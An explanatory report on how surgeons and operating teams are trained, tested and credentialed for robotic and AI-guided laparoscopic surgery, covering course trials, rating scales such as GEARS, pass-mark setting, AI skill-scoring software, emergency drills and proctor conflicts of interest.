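Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery is a free basic course that 66 experts designed for any console robot. Its seven tasks cover 25 skills and include attaching the robot, tying knots and cutting. Satava, Stefanidis and colleagues tested the course in a randomised trial at 12 centres (*Proving the Effectiveness of the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery (FRS) Skills Curriculum*, 2020).

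The researchers assigned 123 surgeons and trainees to four groups. Three groups took the new course, one on a physical model and two on different virtual reality simulators, and practised until they matched a standard set by experts. The fourth took the robotic training available locally, which at 11 of the 12 centres was all or part of Intuitive's da Vinci course. Before and after training, participants performed five tasks on bird tissue, such as stitching and sealing a vessel. Raters scored the videos without knowing who was operating or whether the video was recorded before or after training.

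All four groups became 32% to 40% faster and made 47% to 55% fewer errors. After training, they did not differ significantly in time or errors.

The new course showed a benefit only after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups and analysed residents, fellows and fully qualified surgeons separately. In that analysis, residents and fellows who had trained on the physical model made fewer errors than those in the local-training group. But some subgroups were very small, with only two fellows in the local-training group and four in the physical-model group completing the trial.

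The phrase "proving the effectiveness" is therefore too strong. The trial is decent evidence that structured practice helps, although everyone took the same test twice and there was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from knowing the test. It is weak evidence that this course is better than the local ones. The researchers did not test anyone in a real operation, for logistical, ethical and financial reasons. Intuitive paid for the trial but did not help design it.

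The Versius course begins with about ten hours of online study, and surgeons must score at least 80% in the accompanying tests. They then spend three and a half days practising with a simulator, physical puzzles and cadavers. In a study of 17 surgeons, observers rated their skill out of 30. The mean score rose from 21.0 at the first assessment to 23.4 at the end. Ten surgeons moved up a skill category, five stayed in the same one and two fell narrowly from intermediate to novice.

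That gain is modest, but it leaves out the surgeons' earliest learning because they had already practised on the simulator before the first assessment. The study also had no comparison group and used cadavers, which do not bleed.

On a few simulator tasks, surgeons with some experience of other robots moved the instruments less efficiently than surgeons with none. The researchers suspect that habits from those robots interfered, because Versius has hand controls for some functions that other robots put on pedals. Similar habits could be dangerous with robotic cameras. A surgeon used to a camera that stops when the pedal is released may release the pedal and assume that a different camera has stopped too.

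### How the Hominis course works

The course for Hominis, the gynaecological robot, closely ties what users learn to what could go wrong. The maker identified the critical tasks for its human factors test and then built them into the training, according to the FDA summary on Innolitics. Both surgeons and operating room staff take the course.

Users learn what each component does and how it fits into the operation. Instructors assess them in every phase and report anything unexpected, such as a task that takes too long. Users must also meet the preset criteria mentioned earlier before their first supervised operations.

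The human factors test divided the critical tasks by role. Sterile staff draped the robot, and non-sterile staff installed the motor units. The surgeon at the console was responsible for the emergency-off button and the manual release tool.

Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder to approve a surgeon too early because they are nearly ready or their hospital is impatient to start. The summary gives neither the criteria nor the number of supervised operations, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the course is or compare it with the RCS England minimums.

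### What AI adds

Surgeons using an AI-guided camera first need to know which mode it is in. An earlier version of Maestro, which the FDA cleared in June 2024, used lights, a touchscreen and vibration to show its status, according to Innolitics. Vibration is useful because the surgeon can feel it without looking away from the video. But the vibration indicated whether the arm was holding its position, and that version did not yet have ScoPilot, the instrument-following mode. Surgeons therefore have to learn what each signal means on the version they use.

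Operators also need to know which conditions make the software fail, such as smoke or crossed instruments. Showing surgeons recordings of the software failing in each condition, next to recordings where it works, would teach this better than a list in a manual, which is easy to forget.

Even senior surgeons need practice checking the software's output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which more experienced radiologists were less likely to follow wrong suggestions but still sometimes did. Exercises should therefore mix right and wrong outputs unpredictably. If every output were wrong, surgeons would learn only to ignore the software.

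Takeover exercises, like human factors tests, should come without warning, while the surgeon is busy with something else.

Finally, surgeons must be able to finish an operation without the AI. *The digital scalpel* argues that training must preserve basic operative skills because the AI will not always be available. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* notes that a trainee who gets continuous step-by-step prompts may complete an operation without learning the anatomy, the order of the steps or how to handle a failure. Batra and Kossack (2025), in *2025 Healthcare Robotics Summit Recap*, compare such surgeons to drivers who have only driven an automatic and may need to drive a manual car in an emergency.

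With a robotic camera holder, the assistant's skills matter too. Junior surgeons learn to hold the laparoscope by doing it. If a robot holds it every day, fewer people get that practice, and the person who takes over when the robot fails may never have held one.

Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery does not teach surgeons to supervise AI, because its designers limited it to robots under the surgeon's total control. The closest experiments measured supervision skills but did not teach them. One of these, the driving task on a da Vinci console, tested how people took over after an alarm. Instructors could adapt it for training by removing the alarm and replacing the road with an operation.

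Surgeons seem to want such training. *Comparative analysis of perceptions on artificial intelligence in surgery* reports a survey of surgeons and medical students in Ireland. Of those who responded, 72.3% had no training in or exposure to surgical AI, and 86.2% were interested in getting some. All the consultants wanted more about AI in the surgical curriculum, but only 47% of the surgical trainees did. The trainees may feel that their curriculum is full.

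### Emergency drills and the rest of the team

Supervised operations are a poor way to learn about emergencies, because emergencies are rare. *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026) reports that surgeons switch to another method in about 1% of robotic operations. At that rate, a surgeon has about a one in ten chance of seeing a switch during ten supervised operations, and not every switch is an emergency. Nurses and other staff meet more emergencies over a career because they work with several surgeons. *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI* reports that 7 of 25 staff in a Brazilian hospital had experienced an emergency undocking (the rapid removal of a robot from the patient), mostly because of power failures and system instability.

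Ryan and colleagues asked 52 people who work with surgical robots, most of them surgeons, what a team should do in an emergency. Over four rounds, the panel agreed on 37 statements. The surgeon should declare the emergency aloud and specify which arms to remove, and the team should stop everything else and confirm they have heard. If there is time, the team should straighten the instruments and release them from the tissue before taking them out. An arm that is controlling bleeding should stay in place until someone has another way to control it. If the patient's heart has stopped or nobody can control the bleeding, the instruments should come out immediately, but only when the surgeon gives the order.

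The panel did not vote on the order of the steps as a whole, and nobody has tested the procedure. About a third of the members had never attended an emergency undocking. None was primarily a scrub or circulating nurse, although the procedure has circulating staff drive the robot away. Twelve of the statements also depend on the robot's design. A team using a camera holder would have fewer instruments to remove, but it would still need to know whether the second arm was holding anything important.

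Small mechanical details can cause long delays. *Standardising robotic system setup*, another expert consensus, warns that staff can't drive the patient cart away while any arm is attached to a port tube, even if the tube is already out of the patient. Staff also need to know where to find the key for opening an instrument's jaws by hand and the lever for moving the cart without power. The experts did not agree that teams should assign emergency roles in every briefing before surgery, perhaps because emergencies are rare. But assigning them takes less than a minute, and in the Versius test two people left a brake off because each thought a colleague had applied it.

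Drills make teams faster, at least in simulation. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, the average time to start chest compressions fell from 58.2 seconds to 31.8 over three rounds. Removing a da Vinci took about 21 seconds, compared with 41 for the other robot, but the difference did not significantly affect how soon compressions began. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a study in which a team simulated an emergency switch to open surgery 20 times and cut the time it took by 55.2%. After the first attempt, the team improved its leadership, defined everyone's role and rearranged the room. Many of the errors came from people doing things in the wrong order or getting in each other's way.

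Teams that repeat a scenario also learn what is coming, so they would probably improve less in a real emergency. *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery* (Ballas, Cesta and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that partly addresses this. Surgeons faced one of two scenarios with people playing the rest of the team, attended a review session and then took a final test, all within a month. A hospital could go further by keeping the final scenario secret.

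Bedside assistants also need their own training for routine work. *Patient‐side performance metrics and errors in robotic surgery* found that assistants made about one fewer error for every three operations they took part in. It recommends practising with every instrument beforehand, using standard phrases and confirming with the surgeon before placing a clip. RCS England also recommends that assistants repeat instructions back, because a surgeon at a console may not be able to see the patient or the assistant.

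### An example programme for an instrument-following laparoscope

The programme below is an untested illustration, not Moon Surgical's own course. It assumes a camera holder like Maestro, with a second arm that can hold tissue, and a surgeon who is already competent at keyhole surgery. Each row starts from a critical task, as in a use-related risk analysis.

| Critical task | Exercise | Pass criterion |
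|---|---|---|
| Start following the intended instrument | On a training model, the surgeon starts following ten times, alternating between two similar graspers | The camera follows the intended grasper all ten times |
| Know which mode is active | The instructor freezes a simulated operation ten times and asks whether following is on and, if so, which instrument the camera is following | All ten answers are correct |
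| Recognise conditions that defeat the software | The surgeon watches 20 clips, half of them with smoke, blood, a hidden tip or crossed instruments, and decides whether to use following | The surgeon rejects all ten unsuitable clips and accepts at least eight of the others |
| Stop the camera when it follows the wrong instrument | While the surgeon is stitching, the software switches to the wrong instrument three times without warning | The surgeon stops the camera within 30 mm each time |
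| Remove the robot in an emergency | The power fails while the second arm is holding tissue, and the simulated patient's heart stops | The team opens the grasper before withdrawing it, frees the laparoscope and moves the cart clear within 60 seconds |
| Finish without the robot | The surgeon completes a simulated gallbladder removal while a colleague holds the laparoscope | The surgeon finishes without a critical error or help from the robot |

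The exact numbers matter less than the reasons for them. A surgeon who distrusted the software completely would reject all the unsuitable clips, so the third exercise also requires accepting most of the suitable ones. The fourth limits distance instead of time because distance determines whether the laparoscope touches anything. The 30 mm figure comes from the earlier bowel example.

Before the emergency exercise, the team should decide who supports the laparoscope, who opens the grasper and who moves the cart. A team that normally operates without a camera assistant should do the exercise with its usual staff, because extra people would make it unrealistically easy.

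Passing the fourth exercise would not prove that a surgeon is reliable. Someone who misses one failure in five would still catch all three about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The exercise would need 14 failures to bring that surgeon's chance of passing below 5%. Anyone who met that many in an afternoon would start to expect them, so the hospital could spread them over several months of simulator sessions. After a software update, it could repeat only the exercises that the update affects, such as the clips and the wrong-instrument test.

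The whole programme would probably take most of a day. In a promotional article from Surgical Robotics Technology, the French surgeon Mercoli says one hour of on-site training was enough to start using Maestro. His hospital's team needed Moon Surgical's staff for only six procedures. Mercoli co-wrote the two French studies of Maestro.

The claim is plausible for the basic arms. In the gastric bypass study by Azagury and colleagues, one surgeon had used Maestro once before and the other nine times, yet the longest operations were not concentrated at the start. But both surgeons had performed several thousand keyhole operations, and Azagury and colleagues call for proper studies of the learning curve. An hour would also leave little time to practise handling failures, and a surgeon can use a camera for months before it first fails seriously.

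### Whether to make training mandatory

Supporters of mandatory training can point to the differences between hospitals' requirements, such as those in the Taylor case. A common minimum would protect patients at the least demanding hospitals and help surgeons resist pressure to start early. It would also ensure that nurses and assistants got time for drills, which a busy hospital might otherwise cancel.

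This training takes considerable time. Under the RCS England minimums, an established consultant would need 30 hours of simulation and two observed operations before starting supervised surgery. If each operation takes three hours, that is 36 hours, plus 30 hours of a proctor's time for the ten supervised operations. Most of the patients would have needed surgery anyway, but a small hospital may struggle to release its surgeons or find a proctor. Some robots allow remote observation, which can reduce travel. If the rules were too demanding, some patients would lose access to a robot that might have helped them, and none of the training studies above shows how many injuries the extra hours would prevent.

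Mandatory training can also make hospitals more dependent on the company that sells the robot. RCS England recommends that the company pay for the initial training, and visiting proctors must be on the company's approved list. The company earns money when surgeons start operating, so it has a reason to keep the course short and the pass mark low. But it also knows the software's weaknesses better than anyone else and may be the only organisation that can reproduce them in a simulator.

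Some training is independent of the manufacturers. The Institute for Surgical Excellence, a non-profit, runs Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery and other courses for several robots. RCS England recommends that companies have their courses accredited by the college, and that hospitals use their own proctors where they can. But a general course can't teach surgeons about faults specific to one version of a product, such as a camera that mixes up two particular graspers.

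A sensible division would be for the maker to disclose the known failures and supply the simulations, while an independent body sets the test and the pass mark. The mandatory part could then be short, requiring surgeons and their teams to demonstrate the critical tasks but setting no fixed number of hours. An experienced surgeon could finish in a day, and a less experienced one could take a week. The evidence for any particular number of hours or supervised operations is too weak to justify writing it into law, but letting a surgeon use an automatic camera on a patient without having practised stopping it is hard to defend.

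## How competence is measured

If surgeons qualify by demonstrating the critical tasks, someone has to decide how good the demonstration must be. Hospitals also have other evidence, such as course certificates, operation counts and patients' results, but some of it is a weaker measure of competence than it seems.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance at a course | Someone taught the surgeon how the system works | Whether the surgeon learned it or still remembers it |
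| Number of operations | The surgeon has had practice | Whether the operations went well, or whether the software ever failed during them |
| Demonstrated skill | What the surgeon can do in a particular test | What the surgeon does months later with nobody watching |
| Patient outcomes | How the patients fared | Whether the surgeon, the team, the illness or luck was responsible |

*Evaluating the evaluators* (Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues, 2025) compared surgeons' operation counts with their skill. Forty-eight surgeons, including trainees, submitted 70 videos of robotic gallbladder removals and hernia repairs, and raters scored them without knowing who was operating. Surgeons who had done more operations generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.65 for gallbladder removals and 0.54 for hernia repairs, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Hospitals are most likely to be unsure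 about surgeons with fewer than 50 operations. Among these surgeons, the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.21, which could easily be chance, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest link.

Operation counts are an even weaker guide to how well someone supervises software. If a camera made a dangerous error in one of every 200 operations on average, a surgeon would have a 61% chance of completing 100 operations without encountering one.

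Outcomes matter most to patients, but judging one surgeon by them takes a long time. Suppose a good surgeon has serious complications in 2% of operations and a poor one in 4%. After 50 operations, the good surgeon has a 64% chance of at least one serious complication, and the poor one has a 13% chance of none. The best surgeon in a hospital may have the worst results, because colleagues refer the hardest cases to them.

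### The GEARS rating scale

The most studied scale for robotic skill is the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS), which Goh, Goldfarb and colleagues (2012), in *Global evaluative assessment of robotic skills*, developed with expert surgeons. A rater watches an operation or a video and gives 1 to 5 points in each of six domains:

- depth perception
- bimanual dexterity, or how well the two hands work together
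- efficiency
- force sensitivity, or how gently the surgeon handles tissue
- autonomy
- robotic control, which covers the instruments and the camera

The total GEARS score runs from 6 to 30. "Autonomy" here means the trainee's independence, not how much the robot does by itself, so a trainee who needs no prompting scores high. *Structured Training in Robotic Abdominal Wall Surgery* describes a study that paired GEARS with the Zwisch scale, a four-point scale that also grades a trainee's independence.

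Goh and colleagues tested GEARS on 25 trainees and four senior surgeons during prostate removals. The experts scored higher than the novices, but the most senior trainees did not differ significantly from the experts. Agreement between raters was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.90. This means that roughly 80% of the variation in scores came from real differences between performances and the rest from disagreement or error. The raters were the senior surgeon, a trained observer and the person operating, so at least some of them knew whose work they were scoring, which could have widened the gap between experts and novices.

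Later studies mostly support the GEARS scale. *Evaluation of objective tools and artificial intelligence in robotic surgery technical skills* (Boal, Anastasiou and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 247 studies, 58 of which used GEARS. Excellent reliability was reported in 21 studies, and low or poor reliability in three.

The results from Laverty and colleagues are less encouraging. For gallbladder removal, trainees averaged 20.21 points and practising surgeons 20.25, probably out of 25, since the published scores cover five domains and omit autonomy. The raters were non-surgeons trained by a commercial company, C-SATS, which said that their agreement was above 0.9 but did not release the data. Even high agreement would not show that the scores distinguish good surgeons from poor ones, because raters who gave everyone a 4 would agree perfectly.

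Another possible explanation is that the trainees really did operate as well as their seniors. All the operations were planned and uncomplicated, and the surgeons chose which videos to submit. Scoring videos of easy operations can't show much about how surgeons cope with difficulty.

### Simulator measures and error checklists

A simulator records measures such as time taken, the distance the instruments travel and number of collisions. It scores everyone by the same rules, which removes disagreement between raters. Boal and colleagues found good evidence that training on two of the main simulators, the da Vinci Skills Simulator and the dV-Trainer, predicts better performance at a real console. But 70 of the 77 simulator studies covered only basic skills.

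Consistent scoring is of little use if the simulation is unrealistic. In *Training benchmarks for the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery virtual reality tasks* (2026), Deravi, Behrens and colleagues had five surgeons, each with more than 250 robotic operations, perform the course's six tasks on a simulator. The surgeons scored zero in four of the ten recorded knot-tying attempts because the virtual tower holding the thread tore off. The thread also slipped when surgeons wrapped it around the instrument in the usual way, so some switched to techniques they would not use on a patient.

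Raters can also use an error checklist, such as Observational Clinical Human Reliability Analysis (OCHRA), to record each error in a video and its consequence. *Deep learning prediction of error and skill in robotic prostatectomy suturing* reports an average of about 46 errors per video, with two raters' counts differing by about six. Surgeons with higher scores on OSATS, an older rating scale for surgical skill in general, tended to make fewer errors. The correlation was only moderate (−0.44), so a surgeon can look fluent and still make many small errors.

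An error count also gives a trainee something specific to work on, which a total GEARS score, such as 23, does not. In a British course described in *Development and evaluation of a societal core robotic surgery accreditation curriculum*, the most common error was poor use of the instruments' jointed tips, which caused problems such as delays and minor collisions.

Checklists can also cover the rest of the job. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* describes a 69-item checklist for preparing a robot and attaching it to the patient. The checklist applies to only one type of robot, which is probably unavoidable for tasks that depend on where the manufacturer put a lever or a button.

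### How examiners set a pass mark

The simplest method is to have experts take the test and require trainees to match their results. Deravi and colleagues based their pass marks on the experts' average time and median score. To pass the ring transfer task, for example, a trainee must finish within 92 seconds and score at least 94 out of 100. On most tasks, about half of the experts' attempts fall short of such a mark. It is a reasonable target for repeated practice, though it would be harsh for a single exam.

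With this method, any flaws in the test carry over into the pass mark. Because of the faulty thread, a trainee needs only 54 points to pass knot tying. On two other tasks, three medical students met both the time and score requirements on their first attempt, although none reported having used the simulator before. Deravi and colleagues acknowledge that passing may not fully reflect the skills that robotic surgery requires.

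Some examiners set the required score below the expert average. *Training in Robotic Surgery* describes a European study in which researchers compared thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% of the mean expert score and chose 75%.

The contrasting-groups method instead compares the scores of people judged competent with those of people judged not competent, and sets the pass mark where the two score distributions cross. Suppose the competent group averages 80 points, the other group averages 50, and both have a standard deviation of 10. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, the curves cross at 65. With that pass mark, about 7% of the competent group would fail and 7% of the other group would pass. If the mark were raised to 70, only 2% of the other group would pass, but 16% of the competent group would fail.

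Setting the pass mark at the crossing point gives equal weight to wrongly failing a surgeon and wrongly passing one. A surgeon who wrongly fails has to practise more, but one who wrongly passes may injure a patient, so a higher mark often makes sense. *Setting proficiency standards for simulation-based mastery learning of short antegrade femoral nail* used the method for a hip fracture simulator and raises the concern that its pass marks are too low for deciding when novices can start operating on patients under supervision.

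Researchers often sort surgeons by experience instead of judging their competence. Boal and colleagues found that studies of AI skill assessment set the threshold for an "expert" anywhere from 50 to more than 2,500 operations. Under the lower thresholds, a surgeon with 300 operations and bad habits would be classed as competent and would lower the pass mark.

Some tasks don't separate novices from experienced surgeons well enough for any pass mark to work. *Simulation-based assessment of robotic cardiac surgery skills* found reliable pass marks for two heart surgery tasks. On a third, in which surgeons free an artery from the chest wall, one possible pass mark would have passed many novices and another would have failed many experienced surgeons. A single measure can also separate the groups poorly. In *Training benchmarks based on validated composite scores*, 82% of novices met the benchmark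 for not applying energy outside the marked area.

GEARS has no well-supported pass mark, according to Boal and colleagues. A hospital that requires 24 out of 30 is therefore relying mainly on its own judgement.

### Whether higher scores mean safer operations

In the best-known study of skill and outcomes, 20 American surgeons each submitted one video of a keyhole gastric bypass, and at least ten other surgeons rated each video. The patients of higher-rated surgeons had fewer complications and deaths, according to *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology*. The same review describes a study of 175 rectal operations in which patients had more early complications when the surgeon made more errors.

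Other results conflict. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* reviews a study in which the odds of a major complication after stomach removal were 6.5 times as high when the surgeon's OSATS score was low. The study covered only 61 operations, and its confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 26. Another study in the review found no difference in outcomes between the top and bottom quarters of surgeons.

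The evidence is thinner for many of the tools hospitals might use. *Objective technical skills assessment in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Mainwaring, Guidozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 studies of skill assessment in keyhole gallbladder removal and found none that evaluated an assessment tool's effect on patient safety. *The robotic PIANO* cites a review of 17 studies of basic robotic training, none of which measured patient outcomes or how trainees behaved at work afterwards.

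A very low score is a good reason to hold a surgeon back, but nobody knows how much complication rates differ between surgeons who score 23 and those who score 25.

### Testing whether surgeons catch a machine's error

None of the scales above gives points for noticing a machine's mistake. The reviews by Boal and Mainwaring describe no tool that does, though both excluded scales for non-technical skills. One of those scales, Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons, rates situation awareness but has no separate item for catching software errors.

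GEARS could give misleading scores when AI guides the camera. Its robotic control score includes camera handling, so a surgeon could earn points for the software's work. A surgeon who paused to check whether the camera was following the right instrument might lose points for efficiency.

A direct test is to stage failures in a simulator and count how many the surgeon catches in time. The simulator can log when each failure began and when the surgeon stopped the camera, so the result does not depend on a rater's opinion.

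The number of failures in a test strongly affects a surgeon's chance of catching them all. In the three-failure exercise from the example programme, a surgeon who catches 80% of tracking failures has a 51% chance of catching all three. In a ten-failure test, the chance of catching all ten falls to 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The table compares this surgeon with two better ones, assuming that catching one failure does not affect the chance of catching the next.

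| Pass mark | Surgeon who catches 80% | Surgeon who catches 95% | Surgeon who catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | 51% pass | 86% pass | 97% pass |
| 10 out of 10 | 11% pass | 60% pass | 90% pass |
| At least 9 out of 10 | 38% pass | 91% pass | Over 99% pass |
| At least 27 out of 30 | 12% pass | 94% pass | Over 99% pass |

Requiring ten out of ten fails most surgeons who catch only 80% of errors, but it also fails 40% of those who catch 95%. Allowing one miss fails fewer of the stronger surgeons but passes more than a third of the weaker ones. Only the longer test does well at both passing the stronger surgeons and failing the weaker ones.

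Retakes make a short test weaker still. With one retake, the surgeon who catches 80% of failures has a 76% chance of passing the three-failure test. Even a perfect score is limited evidence, because a surgeon who catches ten out of ten failures could plausibly have a true detection rate as low as 74%, by the same 95% bound used for the human factors tests.

The hospital should spread thirty failures over several sessions and vary their causes, because a surgeon might catch every failure caused by smoke and miss every one caused by crossed instruments. The test also needs long stretches without any failure. Otherwise, a surgeon who stopped the camera every few seconds would get a perfect score.

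The hospital has to decide what detection rate is good enough before it chooses a pass mark. A rate of 80% may be acceptable for a slow camera with plenty of room around it. For a faster arm close to an artery, even 99% may be too low, and no test of practical length could confirm a higher rate. The manufacturer would then have to make the arm safer instead of relying on the surgeon.

### How software scores a surgeon

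Expert raters are expensive and slow, so researchers have tried to automate the scoring. In some systems, the robot records the positions of its arms and controls many times a second, and software looks for movement patterns, such as short, smooth paths, that go with high scores from experts. Other systems learn from video in much the same way. *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery* (2026) describes an attempt to score surgeons while they are still stitching, which would let trainees correct themselves as they practise.

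In the review by Boal and colleagues, nearly 60% of the methods that sorted surgeons by skill in simulated tasks were more than 90% accurate. Accuracy in real operations ranged from 67% to 100%. But the median study included only eight surgeons, and if the same surgeon appears in both the training data and the test data, the software may learn to recognise that person's habits instead of skill.

*Toward Cross-Rubric Surgical Skill Assessment via Joint Embedding Prediction* (Cheng, Abdul-Muhsin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that rates surgical skill from video. The software converts short clips from a video into a set of numbers, does the same with written descriptions of poor, average and good performance, and calculates where the video falls between them. In a test on 46 videos of medical students stitching by hand, it assigned about 85% to the correct one of three skill levels.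 Each student's videos were kept together in either the training set or the test set, so the software was not tested on students it had trained on.

The team then tested a more flexible version of the software on robotic tasks it had not been trained on. Its scores correlated with an expert's at only 0.27 for stitching and 0.25 for knot tying. Ranking people by how fast they finished matched the expert's scores more closely, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.72.

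*SurgSkill-Bench* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement on 214 one-minute training videos. Its best video-only model was off by an average of 0.15 points on a five-point scale. But the records of who appeared in each video were incomplete, so the same trainees may have been in both the training and test data. The result also depended heavily on how the software chose frames. With evenly spaced frames, the same model was off by 0.48 points.

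General-purpose AI models have done poorly at rating surgical skill. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How to "train" a surgeon?*, tested 17 of them on gallbladder operations. The best agreement with expert ratings was 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Always guessing the most common rating gave a smaller average error than any of the models. The models were small or fairly old, such as GPT-4o-mini, so the results are weak evidence of what today's leading models can do.

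Few studies have tested AI scoring under the conditions in which a hospital would use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery* found 37 studies of AI for skill assessment and training, of which only about five used real operations and three tested the software at other centres. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that equipment, camera angle, the patient's build or a surgeon's preferred style could distort a score. Better reference ratings would also help, such as those in *Association Between Video-Derived Digital Operative Metrics and GEARS Scores in Robotic Surgery*, where seven experts independently scored each video without knowing who was operating.

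### Bias between groups of surgeons

SAIS is an AI system that uses video of robotic prostate surgery to rate a surgeon's stitching as low or high skill. In *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (2023), Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues trained it at a Californian centre and also tested it at hospitals in Houston and Germany. They checked how often its low ratings were correct.

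When software rated one stitching skill in Houston, 57% of its low ratings were correct for surgeons with up to 100 robotic operations, compared with 80% for more experienced surgeons. In California, 85% were correct for the less experienced group and 75% for the more experienced one. A hospital therefore can't assume that software found fair elsewhere will be fair to its own surgeons. These percentages also depend on how common low skill is in each group, so some of the difference may not be bias.

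SAIS also wrongly downgraded surgeons at different rates depending on the size of the patient's prostate, which surgeons usually can't choose. As a partial remedy, the researchers trained SAIS to predict which moments in a video human experts considered important. This improved the figure for the worst-affected group by up to 32% in California but helped only occasionally in Houston.

The scores may still be linked to patients' recovery. *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos* reports that the odds of regaining bladder control within three months were 1.31 times as high when SAIS rated the stitching as high skill. If half the patients in the low-skill group recovered, about 57% of the high-skill group would. But this analysis counted several clips from each operation as separate results, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. With one result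 per operation, the odds ratio was 1.89, but the confidence interval (0.95 to 3.76) included 1, which would mean no link.

### Independent scores and control of the data

Robot makers often control the movement data, and some supply the simulator as well, despite their financial interest in a low pass mark. If each maker also used its own score, a hospital could not tell whether 90% on one robot was better than 80% on another.

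Independent scores would make such comparisons easier, and outside researchers could check them. GEARS already works with any console robot that records video. SAGES, an American surgical society, acquired Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery in 2025 and plans to develop it into a standard programme like the one it has for keyhole surgery. The Institute for Surgical Excellence's *Improving Surgical Care and Patient Outcomes for Emerging Technologies* describes an effort to bring surgeons, engineers, medical societies and manufacturers together to plan how AI should assess surgeons.

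Although products fail in different ways, an outside body could require every maker to report the same measures, such as the share of staged failures that surgeons caught and how far the camera moved before they stopped it.

Running such a system requires many videos, and it is unclear who should control them. Cahill, Duffourc and Gerke note in *Surgical Video Data* that patients, doctors, hospitals and technology companies all have an interest in these recordings, and that nobody has settled whether they belong in the patient's medical record. According to SAGES's *Minutes Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2025), the task force discussed whether the society should try to claim ownership of AI models, and wanted a "hook" to persuade trainees to submit videos.

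Surgeons might need persuading to have their operations scored, partly because they fear lawsuits. If a patient is injured, a lawyer could use a low score from the previous month as evidence that the hospital should have stopped the surgeon from operating. Some American states protect hospitals' internal quality reviews from use in court, but that protection may not cover scores held by a company or kept in the patient's record. Surgeons worried about this may switch off the recording or submit only their best operations, which would make the scores less useful.

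Patients have a strong argument for preserving recordings, because a recording may be the only way to find out what went wrong, and it can also clear a surgeon. A reasonable compromise would be to keep simulator practice scores confidential, so that surgeons can fail safely while they learn, and to preserve the video and event logs whenever a patient is seriously harmed.

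## How hospitals grant and renew permission to operate

Even a surgeon with excellent test scores needs the hospital's permission to operate with a robot. The hospital first checks the surgeon's licence, education and training, which is called credentialing, and then decides whether to grant permission, which is called privileging. Alisa Coker, who helped build Johns Hopkins' robotic credentialing programme, compared credentialing to a key to the garage and privileging to the key to one of the cars (Fox, 2025, *Special Session Focuses on Credentialing and Privileging in Robotic Surgery*).

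### From a course certificate to independent practice

Policies differ, but most follow roughly these steps.

| Step | Evidence | Who decides | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training | Course certificates and simulator scores | The course provider, often the maker | The maker earns more when more surgeons qualify |
| Supervised operations | A form for each operation | The proctor | The maker may choose or pay the proctor |
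| Permission to operate alone | The training record and the proctor's letter | A hospital committee | The hospital wants to use an expensive robot |
| List of permitted procedures | The surgeon's experience of each operation | The committee, advised by the proctor | The department may want to offer more procedures |
| Monitoring and renewal | Case logs, complications and sometimes videos | The committee | Members may be judging close colleagues |

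*The current state of surgeon credentialing in the robotic era* (Green, Levy and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of supervisor. A preceptor is responsible for the patient and can perform the whole operation, while a proctor only observes and evaluates. RCS England uses "proctor" for both and expects either to be able to take over the operation. A hospital that requires "three proctored cases" should therefore specify which kind it means.

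Some hospitals adjust the number of proctored operations to the surgeon's experience. A policy from Stony Brook Medicine in New York required five from newcomers to robotics, three from surgeons who had done at least 30 robotic operations during their training, and none from those who had done more than ten in the past year. The hospital then reviewed each surgeon's first five independent operations.

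Hospitals usually grant permission for specific procedures. This is harder for rare operations, because a surgeon may take years to reach any set number of cases. Harley, Fong and colleagues (2023) conclude in *What credentials are required for robotic‐assisted surgery in reconstructive and functional urology?* that, for this reason, case numbers can't serve as the measure of competence in their field.

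With an AI-guided camera, a hospital could also limit permission by function. It might let a surgeon use Maestro's basic arms but not ScoPilot, its instrument-following mode, until the surgeon passes a test with staged tracking failures. Proctored operations are a poor substitute for that test. If the camera made a dangerous error once in 200 operations, a proctor who watched ten would have only a 5% chance of seeing how the surgeon responded to one. A hospital should also check that its robotics policy covers camera holders, since a policy written for console robots may not.

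### When the maker pays the proctor

The company that sells the robot usually recommends the proctor and may also pay for the visit. Burke, Devine and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic surgery governance structures*, warn that this could bias the assessment. The company gains a user when the proctor approves a surgeon, and a proctor who often refuses may not be invited back. Even an honest proctor could be swayed to give a borderline surgeon the benefit of the doubt.

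Green and colleagues say that hospitals often bring in proctors from elsewhere because a proctor who knows the surgeon may be biased. But an outsider is more likely to come from the company's list. A colleague depends less on the company but has to keep working with a surgeon they have failed. RCS England prefers colleagues, partly because they cost less and partly because visitors have "no specific allegiance" to the hospital.

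A hospital could reduce both problems by paying the proctor itself and having a second reviewer, who doesn't know who the surgeon is, score a video of one operation. The proctor would still be there to protect the patient but would no longer be the only person assessing the surgeon.

The company that makes the robot may also be involved in the final decision. Under the RCS England process, the surgeon gives the hospital committee a letter of competence from the proctor, supported by the company's team. Harris, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Training and credentialing in robotic general surgery*, argue for independent credentialing bodies because vendor-led certification often has no outside oversight. RCS England also wants surgeons to tell patients about any financial ties to the company and say whether a proctor will be present.

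### What 42 American hospitals required

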